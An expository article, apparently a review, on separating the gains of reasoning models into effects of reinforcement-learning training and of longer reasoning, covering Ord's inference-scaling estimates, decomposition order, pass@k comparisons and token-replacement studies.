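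This is evidence that a small model can learn to use a short chain of thought well, but it doesn't measure the fixed-length gain, because GPT-4o isn't L1's starting model. The two models differ in their original training data and in every later stage of training, and any of these differences could explain the lead.

According to the survey by Zhu and Li, L1 was trained from the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same model that gained 22 points in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Comparing L1 with that model at equal length would be more informative but hard to do fairly, because models without this kind of training largely ignore a stated limit. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B, without such training, that it had 4,000 tokens for reasoning, its average response on AIME fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400. An evaluator would therefore have to cut the starting model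 off and force an answer, while L1 could adjust its reasoning to the limit from the first token.

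## Splitting a gain between training and longer reasoning

Zavidnyi and colleagues had their models' weights from before and after training, so they could score both versions at any token budget. Outsiders can usually test only the released versions of commercial models, and they don't know for certain which one a company started from. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless estimated how much of one commercial model's gain came from longer reasoning, and concluded that most of it did.

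### Ord's method

Ord studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Users can run it with "extended thinking" off, or on with different token budgets. He assumed its starting model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. The scores and average output lengths came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

He plotted the trained model's accuracy against the logarithm of its average output length, with one point for each setting. The points lie close to a straight line:

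accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

On such a line, every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points, *b*. Ord followed the line back to the starting model's average length to estimate what the trained model would score at that length. He subtracted the starting model's actual score and called the difference the "RL boost", the part of the gain that comes from training when length is held fixed. He attributed the rest to inference scaling, his term for using more computation on each answer.

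| Test | Points from training | Points from longer reasoning | Total gain | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in a set of school competition questions, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME. The trained model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the starting model on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA.

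Ord argues that his conclusion only gets stronger if he has the wrong starting model. Anthropic may have made other improvements before the reasoning training, and these would account for some of the 6 points on MATH, leaving even less for reinforcement learning. That seems right for the 6 points, but a better starting model might also have made better use of long reasoning, so some of the 28 points might not come from reasoning training either.

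The straight line is another simplification, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. An S-shaped curve flattens out near the bottom, so it would give the trained model a higher score at short lengths than the line does and attribute more of the gain to training. Ord accepts that the straight line makes the 92% for Mock AIME too high, but says that training's share stays much smaller whichever S-curve he fits. In a later online comment, he also guesses that accuracy will rise more slowly once a chain of thought outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. From then on, the model has to work from a compressed summary of its earlier reasoning.

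Ord also had to extend the line beyond the data. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about twice as much as the starting model, so he had no measurement at the length where he estimated the trained model's score. A gain of 28 points over a 30-fold increase in tokens is about 6 points per doubling. If accuracy were flat over the unmeasured doubling, the effect of training on MATH would be 12 points instead of 6. Longer reasoning would still account for 22 of the 34 points, so his main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact shape of the line.

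### An estimate of about half

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had compared the same two Claude models earlier, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), and found a roughly even split. They used a different unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the starting model's pre-training compute to match the trained model's score. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

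To calculate the factor, Ho and Berg fitted an S-curve to the scores of a family of models with different amounts of pre-training compute. They found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, then divided it by the starting model's pre-training compute. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, compared with GPT-4o, the factor on GPQA Diamond was about 9. For the Claude models, the factors ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

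They then split the Claude gain by switching thinking off. They attributed the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without thinking to training, and the further gain from turning thinking on to longer reasoning. These factors multiply, so if a tenfold gain were split evenly, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

Ho and Berg disagree with Ord partly because they measure the gain in different units. On an S-curve, equal steps in accuracy don't correspond to equal multiples of compute, so half of the compute-equivalent gain need not be half of the gain in points. The rest of the disagreement comes from response length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the step that Ho and Berg attribute to training includes some longer reasoning. They mention this as a source of uncertainty, while Ord corrects for it by reading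 his line at the starting model's response length.

We can estimate the size of this effect from Ord's line. On MATH, doubling the length adds about 6 points and tripling it adds about 9. With thinking switched off, we would therefore attribute 12 to 15 of the 34 points to training, instead of 6. On Mock AIME, the line rises by about 30 points per tenfold increase in length, so we would attribute 13 to 18 of the 49 points to training, instead of 4.

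The split also depends on how long the trained model is allowed to reason. With 10 times the starting model's tokens on MATH instead of 30, longer reasoning would add about 19 points, or 76% of a smaller total gain, and with three times, its share would be 60%. Ho and Berg make the same point about their own figures. They also warn that they had little data, that test questions may have leaked into training, and that they ignored other progress in pre-training, which could make their estimate of the total gain too low.

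### Two orders for one gain

Ord and Ho and Berg all calculate training's share of the gain first and longer reasoning's share second. The reverse order is equally valid and can completely change the split.

Let *A*(*M*, *L*) be the accuracy of model *M* at length *L*. The starting model is *s*, with length *L*₀, and the trained model is *t*, with length *L*₁. The reported gain is

*A*(*t*, *L*₁) − *A*(*s*, *L*₀)

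If we change the model first and then the length, the gain splits into

training: *A*(*t*, *L*₀) − *A*(*s*, *L*₀)

length: *A*(*t*, *L*₁) − *A*(*t*, *L*₀)

If we change the length first and then the model, it splits into

length: *A*(*s*, *L*₁) − *A*(*s*, *L*₀)

training: *A*(*t*, *L*₁) − *A*(*s*, *L*₁)

Each pair adds up to the reported gain because the middle term cancels. Ord's line estimates *A*(*t*, *L*₀), so his method is "training first".

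To calculate both splits, we need all four accuracies. Zavidnyi and colleagues provide them for Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training with an 8,000-token cap. These are the AIME scores in percent:

| Model | Budget of 8,000 tokens | Budget of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Trained model | 50.4 | 56.5 |

Suppose that someone tests the starting model with 8,000 tokens and the trained model with 64,000, and reports a gain of 47.3 points. The two orders divide it like this:

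| Order | Points from training | Points from length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training first | +41.2 | +6.1 | +47.3 |
| Length first | −22.3 | +69.6 | +47.3 |

Counting training first attributes 87% of the gain to training. Counting length first attributes 147% to length and −47% to training. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each measures the effect of training at only one of the two budgets. Each score is uncertain by up to about 10 points, which is far too little to explain the difference between training effects of +41.2 and −22.3 points.

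The two estimates of the training effect differ by

[*A*(*t*, *L*₁) − *A*(*t*, *L*₀)] − [*A*(*s*, *L*₁) − *A*(*s*, *L*₀)]

The difference between the two orders is the benefit of extra length to the trained model minus its benefit to the starting model, which statisticians call an interaction. Here it is 6.1 − 69.6 = −63.5 points. The two orders agree only if extra length helps both models equally. They nearly agreed when Zavidnyi and colleagues forced answers from truncated responses during training, with an effect of −2.2 points in one order and −1.6 in the other.

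For the standard run, averaging the two orders attributes about 9 points to training and 38 to length. But the effect of training isn't 9 points at either budget. It is positive at one and negative at the other, which the average doesn't show.

The split also depends on whether "length" means the token budget or the number of tokens a model actually writes. With a 64,000-token budget, Qwen models trained at the 8,000-token cap averaged about 6,200 tokens on AIME. The starting model must have averaged at least 7,600 with an 8,000-token budget, because 95% of its responses reached the limit. The trained models therefore wrote less with the larger budget than the starting model did with the smaller one, so if length means tokens written, longer reasoning explains none of the 47.3 points.

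A statement such as "82% of the gain comes from longer reasoning" has no definite meaning until we know whether training or reasoning length was changed first, which two lengths were compared, and whether those lengths are token budgets or tokens used.

### Learning to use a long chain of thought

For Claude, the length-first split requires the starting model's score at 30 times its usual length. That score doesn't exist, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no extended thinking to switch on. When Lee and colleagues forced general models to write more, the models' accuracy hardly changed on average. If the same held for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extra length would add nothing to its MATH score, and the split would attribute all 34 points to training instead of 6.

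The main objection to Ord's reading is that the trained model gains 28 points from long reasoning because training taught it to reason at length, so it seems odd to credit those points to longer reasoning rather than to training. In the online discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a follow-up essay by Ord, one commenter argues that more thinking helps any model only up to some level, and that reinforcement learning raises that level. The commenter asks whether xAI could match Grok 4's performance by giving the version from before reinforcement learning 100 times as much computation per answer.

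Ord replies that he agrees about the learning. His essay already says that reinforcement learning made much longer chains of thought productive, and he thinks most of its benefit comes from this. His point is that a developer pays for training once, but someone pays for the longer reasoning every time the model answers a question. He was responding to claims that reasoning training makes models much better at the same token budget, or that the increase in tokens was a one-off and later gains would come from more training.

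The reply holds for cost. The training-first split measures how much better the model gets without costing more per question, which is about 6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MATH. It doesn't show that training contributed only 6 points to what the model can do. If the starting model can't benefit from more tokens, the other 28 points need both the training and the length, and any division of them between the two is a convention. Qwen3.5-4B is the opposite case, since it could already use long reasoning and training took much of that ability away.

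### How training and inference scale

In the follow-up, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord asks what happens when developers scale up reinforcement learning. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One shows AIME accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the compute used per answer. Both plot compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis that covers a factor of about 100.

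Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more compute per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with more training. Ord reads the training slope as half the inference slope. If a tenfold increase in inference adds *b* points and a tenfold increase in training adds *b*/2, then multiplying training by *R* matches multiplying inference by *F* when

(*b*/2) × log₁₀ *R* = *b* × log₁₀ *F*, so *R* = *F*²

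Matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and matching the gain from 3 times more inference takes about 10 times more. Small errors in the slopes change these factors a lot. For example, a rise from 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning is 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times more reinforcement learning, rather than 10,000 times more.

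Ord checks the rule against other OpenAI graphs. On another version of AIME, a training curve for o1 and its successor o3 rises from about 26% to 88% as training increases by a factor of 10,000. He also takes o3 to have had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and finds that o1 needs about 3 times as many tokens to match o3. The same ratio appears between o3 and GPT-5 on two tests. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had another 10 times as much reinforcement learning, but Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's training, and the models may differ in other ways.

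The extra compute needed to follow this curve depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer already does. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, increasing it tenfold saves users two thirds of their tokens and raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in late 2025 that leading companies were close to this point, and that further gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would soon require large increases in total training compute.

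He also estimates that matching one step between GPT generations, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute, would require a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain than the comparison with inference. It relies on earlier estimates, one of them from board games, that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. It then squares the 1,000, which also squares any error in that figure.

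Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) criticises the evidence for the 10,000 figure because the o1 graphs have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. A preprint version of Ord's essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), partly answers this with a copy of the graphs with relative compute marked, which confirms the range of 100. The marked graphs can't answer Epoch AI's other criticism, that the slope depends on the algorithm. In a study of reinforcement-learning methods that Epoch AI cites, one method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the total cost.

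The growth in response length during training may explain part of the shallow slope. Ord had suggested that reinforcement learning scales badly because it extracts so little information from each unit of compute. A commenter on the essay points out that a constant-factor loss of efficiency shifts a curve on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Ord accepts this and looks instead at DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to response length, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. Accuracy that rises steadily with the logarithm of steps then rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

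Ord isn't sure this explains the o1 graph, because the explanation relies on some large assumptions. If it does, part of what looks like a limit on reinforcement learning comes from letting responses grow longer, and a developer could reduce that part by controlling their length.

In the same discussion, Ord uses his slopes to estimate how future gains would divide between training and inference. His simple model suggests scaling inference by twice as many powers of ten as training, for example inference by 10,000 and training by 100. Training then adds 2 × *b*/2 = *b* points and inference adds 4*b*, so training at a fixed number of tokens contributes 20% of the gain. The order of the two increases doesn't affect this split, because the estimate assumes that extra tokens add the same number of points regardless of the amount of training. But it leaves out the main benefit of training by Ord's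 account, which is that it makes longer reasoning usable.

### Whether the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's account. It says that more inference often seems a more efficient use of compute than more reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve by thinking longer. It also agrees that training makes new tasks possible largely by letting the model use longer outputs productively. It disagrees about how long the high cost lasts, because the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly.

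In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for about the same score. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token costs more. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

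*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It uses price data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, so the two estimates aren't fully independent. It attributes the fall to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI adds that developers can train small models to imitate large ones and train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

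At these rates, falling prices would soon offset the 30-fold increase in tokens that Ord found. This would take about 18 months if prices fall tenfold a year, and just over two years if they fall fivefold. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, since very small models may never have strong general abilities. It also says that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so prices for real work may fall more slowly.

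Falling prices don't fully resolve Ord's concern, which is the cost of continuing to improve. Someone who always wants the best model has to pay for its long reasoning while the model is new. In the discussion of his essay, Ord notes that many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI and guesses that $10 is near the limit for most of them. If he is right, companies could raise the cost per question about tenfold once, and after that only as fast as efficiency improves. A commenter replies that models able to do longer tasks are worth more, so customers will pay more. Ord thinks this may be true for some industrial uses, such as programming, but doubts it is true in general.

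*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions whether rising token use always means worse value. It proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose one model costs $1 to run on a task that a person would do for $100, and a newer model costs $10 to run on a task that a person would do for $1,000. The cost is ten times higher, but the fraction is still 1%. On this view, only a rise in the fraction counts as inference scaling, because only that brings the model closer to costing more than a person.

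Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, but this is a conjecture, illustrated with graphs of invented data. The distinction also doesn't change Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models answered the same MATH questions, so using 30 times as many tokens raised the cost relative to a person's by roughly the same factor. The distinction matters more for his forecast, in which he treats rising costs on increasingly hard tasks as a burden.

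### Equal token counts on newer models

The FrontierMath figures show that newer models can do much more with the same number of tokens. They don't show how much of that comes from reinforcement learning, because GPT-5.2 and o4-mini may differ in size, pre-training data and much else. Ord says he couldn't extend his analysis to later generations because comparing public releases would count every other improvement as an effect of reinforcement learning. He adds that staff at the leading companies could easily do the analysis with their own models.

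For models released in 2026, the best evidence comes from the small models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained, because we know exactly what the starting model was. Their results are very different from Ord's. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with an 8,000-token cap and tested with a budget of 64,000, averaged about 4,600 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 11,200 before training, and scored 2.2 points lower. On LiveCodeBench, its average fell from about 38,300 tokens to 8,300, and its score fell by 1 point. At these budgets there is no gain to split, and the benefit of training is that the model uses far fewer tokens for nearly the same accuracy.

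This doesn't contradict Ord's result for Claude, because his percentages describe the move from a model that answers briefly to one that reasons. We shouldn't apply them to further training of a model that already reasons, such as Qwen3.5-4B. We could find the split for a leading 2026 model only if its developer published the accuracy of both the starting and the trained model at two or more reasoning lengths, along with the number of tokens each used.

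## Equal numbers of samples from the starting model

So far, "budget" has mostly meant the length of one answer, but an evaluator can also use it to sample several separate answers to the same question. If the starting model solves a problem once in 16 tries and the trained model solves it every time, training has made the solution much more likely, but the starting model could already produce it.

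### How pass@k works

Suppose that a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly each time it tries. The probability that at least one of *k* independent answers is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over a test's questions. In a made-up test of ten questions, each sample from the starting model has a 10% chance of being correct on every question, while the trained model always solves seven questions and never solves the other three.

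| Answers per question | 1 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 34% | 72% | 81% |
| Trained model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The trained model is seven times as accurate with one try, but the starting model overtakes it at 12.

In practice, evaluators don't know *p*. They sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* contains a correct answer:

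pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With 16 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45.

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can pick out the correct answer. Programmers can often do this by running tests. In mathematics, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer. But in the example, the starting model gives the correct answer only once or twice in 16 tries, so any wrong answer it gave more often would be chosen instead.

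Guessing also inflates pass@k. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time. AIME answers are harder to guess, since they run from 0 to 999, but 1,024 random guesses would still include the right one 64% of the time. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that spreads its wrong answers widely will get some problems right by chance.

### The starting model catches up

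The dispute over what RLVR adds largely goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On mathematics, both models got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The trained models led at small *k*, but the starting models caught up and usually passed them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32B starting model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

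Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH. These are its scores on 821 other problems from the same set:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The table supports a modest version of this conclusion. The loss after 150 steps is under a point, and on MATH500 all six algorithms left pass@256 slightly above the starting score of 96.2%. The narrowing is clearer after longer training.

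The starting model may catch up partly because of format. With this prompt it often wrote badly laid out or nonsensical answers, which lowers its score at *k* = 1. At *k* = 256 it needs only one readable correct answer, so pass@k hides much of the formatting problem.

To check for lucky guesses, the team read each model's correct solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with under 5% accuracy. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that seemed guessable, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So the starting model wasn't only guessing, though the sample is small. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that all the trained model's reasoning already exists in the starting model. Part of that evidence is that the starting model gave high probability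 to the trained model's solutions, which the team checked on two problems.

However, a model trained by distillation to imitate DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its starting model at every *k*, so a starting model's pass@k is not a ceiling for every kind of training.

### Longer training and stricter marking

One reply is that most runs stop too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5B model for much longer and reported that it solved tasks its starting model could not solve even with many samples. The starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it could already reason at length.

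Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 samples per question. Four of them also co-wrote ProRL. They point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so "unreachable" can only mean too rare to appear in the samples taken. They therefore sorted questions by which model solved them at least once. The second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388 questions, while 48 were solved only by the ProRL model and 175 only by the starting model.

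Of the 48 new solutions, 9 were in mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, the first ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of samples. On a harder version of graph colouring, it scored 96% with one sample against the starting model's 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28% against the starting model's 4% with one sample, but 30% against 40% with 1,024.

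These counts don't refute ProRL, because the trained models gained some solutions, though they lost more. Chance affects both the gains and the losses, since a model that solves a question once in 10,000 tries has only a 56% chance of solving it in 8,192. The AIME 2024 result, 93.3% for the starting model and 83.3% for the first ProRL model at 8,192 samples, is particularly weak evidence about reasoning, because that many random guesses would almost certainly include every right answer.

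Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, address lucky answers with CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts a success only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. Yue and colleagues had found that this starting model catches up with the trained one on AIME 2024 given enough samples, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead at every *K* up to 1,024.

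They also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning from a reward that checks only answers. Let *g* be the share of responses with correct reasoning, *a* the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and *b* the chance that faulty reasoning does. With a large group of responses, the average GRPO advantage is

(1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) / *s* for correct reasoning

−*g*(*a* − *b*) / *s* for faulty reasoning

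where *s* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *g* = 0.2, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, these come to about +1.5 and −0.4. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average whenever *a* is larger than *b*. But a faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer still gets a positive advantage, and if correct reasoning never appears among the samples, there is nothing to reinforce. The theorem is compatible with the view that RLVR only makes existing solutions more common.

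The experiment depends on the judge, an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues confirmed its reliability with manual checks, but they count reasoning as correct only if it is both accurate and complete, so a starting model that skips steps could fail even if its method is sound. This standard may favour the fuller style that reasoning training produces.

### How many extra samples match the training

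Few users would sample hundreds of answers, so small sample counts matter more in practice. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many samples a starting model needs to match its trained version when neither gets more than 16. They used seven pairs from SimpleRL-Zoo: Qwen2.5 in four sizes from 0.5B to 14B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models on MATH500, AIME, GPQA-Diamond and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

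They first gave both models the same number of samples and the same decoding policy, meaning the rule for choosing each token. A policy may set the amount of randomness, for example, or exclude improbable tokens. This table shows how many of 24 policies let Qwen2.5-7B match or beat its trained version by pass@k on MATH500:

| Samples from each model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
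| Policies where the starting model catches up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 |

At up to four samples, no policy made up for the missing training. At 16, about half did.

The team then let the starting model use a different policy and a different number of samples from the trained model, which kept its default policy. With so many combinations, some will match the trained model's scores by accident. To guard against this, Sun and colleagues looked for one simple rule that would work at every budget:

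*N*(start) ≈ α × *N*(trained)^β

The result is rounded to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The multiplier α depends partly on the model, and the exponent β on the type of test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule gives these numbers of samples for the starting model:

| Samples from the trained model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (β = 0.6) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| GPQA and IFEval (β = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
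| AIME (β = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On MATH500, two answers from the starting model perform about as well as one from the trained model, and the trained model's advantage shrinks as the number of samples grows. On GPQA and IFEval, the starting model matches the trained model with the same number of samples when its policy is well chosen.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule predicts the trained model's scores from the starting model's with an average error of 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 5.5). The error is smallest on MATH500, at 1.1 points, and largest on GPQA, at 6.8. Across all seven models, the error averages 4.4 points after one adjustment per model based on its MATH500 results. On four tests not used to fit the rule, the error averages 5.0 points. For three models trained with other recipes, errors were between 3.3 and 4.9 points.

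These errors are small enough to suggest that much of the measured gain is equivalent to a few extra samples, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. A simpler baseline, labeled "base greedy" in the study, had an average error of 3.7 points on three of the four tests, and a paired comparison found no clear difference between it and the rule. On AIME, the trained model's score rose only from 6.7% to 10.0% between 1 and 16 samples when the team resampled it. Predicting 8.3% every time would miss by at most 1.7 points, while the rule's average AIME error was 2.7 points.

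The AIME exponent also fails at larger budgets. Two samples from the starting model can't match 256 from the trained one, and the average error grows to 12.5 points above 16 samples. The starting model still produces correct answers at these budgets. At 256 samples, its best policy scored 25% and the trained model's default policy scored 20%, though the intervals overlap with only 60 problems.

The rule also transfers badly to some models. Copying the Qwen2.5-7B settings to Llama gave an average error of 10.2 points, and the adjustment for Llama reduced it to 3.7. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error on MATH500 was 13.9 points even with the adjustment.

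Pass@k also makes the starting model look closer to the trained one than it would be in ordinary use. For six of the pairs, Sun and colleagues scored the most frequent answer instead. By this measure, four of the six starting models could not match their trained versions on MATH500 with any tested policy at up to 16 samples. Training had made the correct answer common enough to win a vote, which matters when there is no answer key. Sun and colleagues limit their claims to training runs of this length, so the study doesn't test ProRL's argument.

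### Replacing a few tokens

The starting model may be able to reach the trained model's solutions because the two differ at only a few points in the text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested this by mixing the two models within one answer. The starting model writes the answer, and before each token a program compares the two models' probabilities for it. If the probabilities differ by more than a set threshold, the trained model chooses that token, and then the starting model continues.

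The study used Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it, with up to 8,000 tokens per answer. The results below are for AIME 2024, averaged over 32 answers per problem. The number of replacements includes only those that changed the token.

| Trained version | Starting model | Trained model | Tokens replaced per answer | Starting model with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8.2% | 25.5% | 38 (3.9%) | over 25% |
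| DAPO | 8.2% | 44.8% | 280 (7.8%) | over 44% |

In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the starting model's tokens into the SimpleRL-Zoo model's answers, or 173 into the DAPO model's, lowered accuracy to roughly the starting model's level.

A second study by the same team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), added a control that replaced tokens at random positions. Accuracy rose much more slowly with this control, so the choice of position matters. The most efficient method replaced a token when the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the starting model did. It matched the trained model on AIME 2024 after replacing about 10% of tokens.

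At the positions where the models differed most, the trained model's top choice was among the starting model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL-Zoo. *Sparse but Critical* therefore describes RLVR as steering the model between options it already considered plausible. This fits the findings of Yue and colleagues, but a sequence of plausible tokens can still be very rare. If a solution needed 38 particular choices and the starting model made each with probability one third, it would make all 38 about once in 10^18 tries. Real solutions allow more variation than that, but changing a small share of tokens may still substantially change what the model can do.

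The experiment also doesn't hold response length fixed. Dividing the number of replaced tokens by their share of all tokens suggests answers of very roughly 1,000 tokens with the SimpleRL-Zoo replacements and 3,600 with the DAPO ones. Some replacements may have helped by making the starting model write longer answers, and the study doesn't separate this effect from that of better choices within the same length.

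### Equal samples and equal tokens

The same problem affects comparisons by pass@k, because one model's samples can be several times as long as the other's. In the invented test of ten questions, suppose the starting model generates 1,000 tokens per answer and the trained model 4,000. With four samples each, the trained model leads by 70% to 34%, but it uses 16,000 tokens per question and the starting model only 4,000. With 16,000 tokens, the starting model can generate 16 answers, and it leads by 81% to 70%.

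The correction can also favour the trained model. After training with a 4,000-token cap, Zavidnyi and colleagues' Qwen3.5-4B model averaged about 5,000 tokens on AIME, down from 27,000. With equal total tokens, it would generate more than five samples for every one from its starting model.

The difference hardly matters for the main pair in Sun and colleagues' study. Over the 24 policies on MATH500, the starting model generated 123.8 million tokens and the trained model 122.1 million, or about 640 per answer for both. We can't assume the same for the DAPO model or for AIME.

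To compare the models by total tokens, an evaluator would need the average length of each model's answers on the same questions, including truncated and repetitive answers. With a total of *B* tokens per question, a model whose answers average *L* tokens gets about *B*/*L* samples, and the evaluator compares the two models' pass@k at those values of *k*. The evaluator would also need to test several values of *B*, since which model does better can depend on *B*, and state the cap on answer length, since a low cap cuts off more answers from the model that writes more. If another model picks the final answer, its tokens count toward the total too.

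Even total tokens can understate how much compute a search uses. Sun and colleagues also tried methods that explore and discard many partial answers before returning one. Eight such runs took about 452 GPU-hours, while all 24 ordinary policies on the starting model took under 5, yet the eight runs recorded only about half as many tokens. The count presumably leaves out most of the discarded text, so a fair comparison has to include everything the model generated.

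## Reasoning length and gains on untrained subjects

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on the kind of problem they were trained on. Training on one subject can also raise accuracy on another. The model may carry over a tendency to write long or short answers, or to put the final answer in a particular place, and either can change its score on the new subject. The gain in accuracy, which people often take as a sign that the model has learned to reason more generally, may therefore come partly from answer length or format.

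### A short training cap and an unfamiliar topic

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, tested how the token cap during training affects accuracy on a new topic. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 900 polynomial problems. In each problem, the model must find one root of an equation as a fraction *n*/*m* in lowest terms, then calculate |*n*| × |*m*|. For example, the largest root of 144*x*³ − 276*x*² − 104*x* − 9 is 9/4, so the answer is 36. The familiar test had 100 new polynomial problems, and the unfamiliar one had 100 arithmetic expressions with mixed operations. Both tests are mathematics, so the unfamiliar one covers a new topic within the same subject.

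They trained separate models with different caps, including 128, 256 and 4,096 tokens, and tested each model twice, once with its own training cap as the budget and once with 4,096 tokens. The second test was needed because a model trained at 256 tokens might do badly on the first just because it ran out of tokens.

Both tests gave the same pattern, which the study presents in graphs without exact scores. Accuracy on the polynomials stopped improving at a cap of 256 tokens and fell slightly at higher caps, while accuracy on the arithmetic kept rising up to 4,096. These are pass@10 results averaged over three training runs. Accuracy with one attempt was noisier but followed the same pattern. A team that chose its cap by testing on polynomials would have stopped at 256 and missed the improvement on arithmetic.

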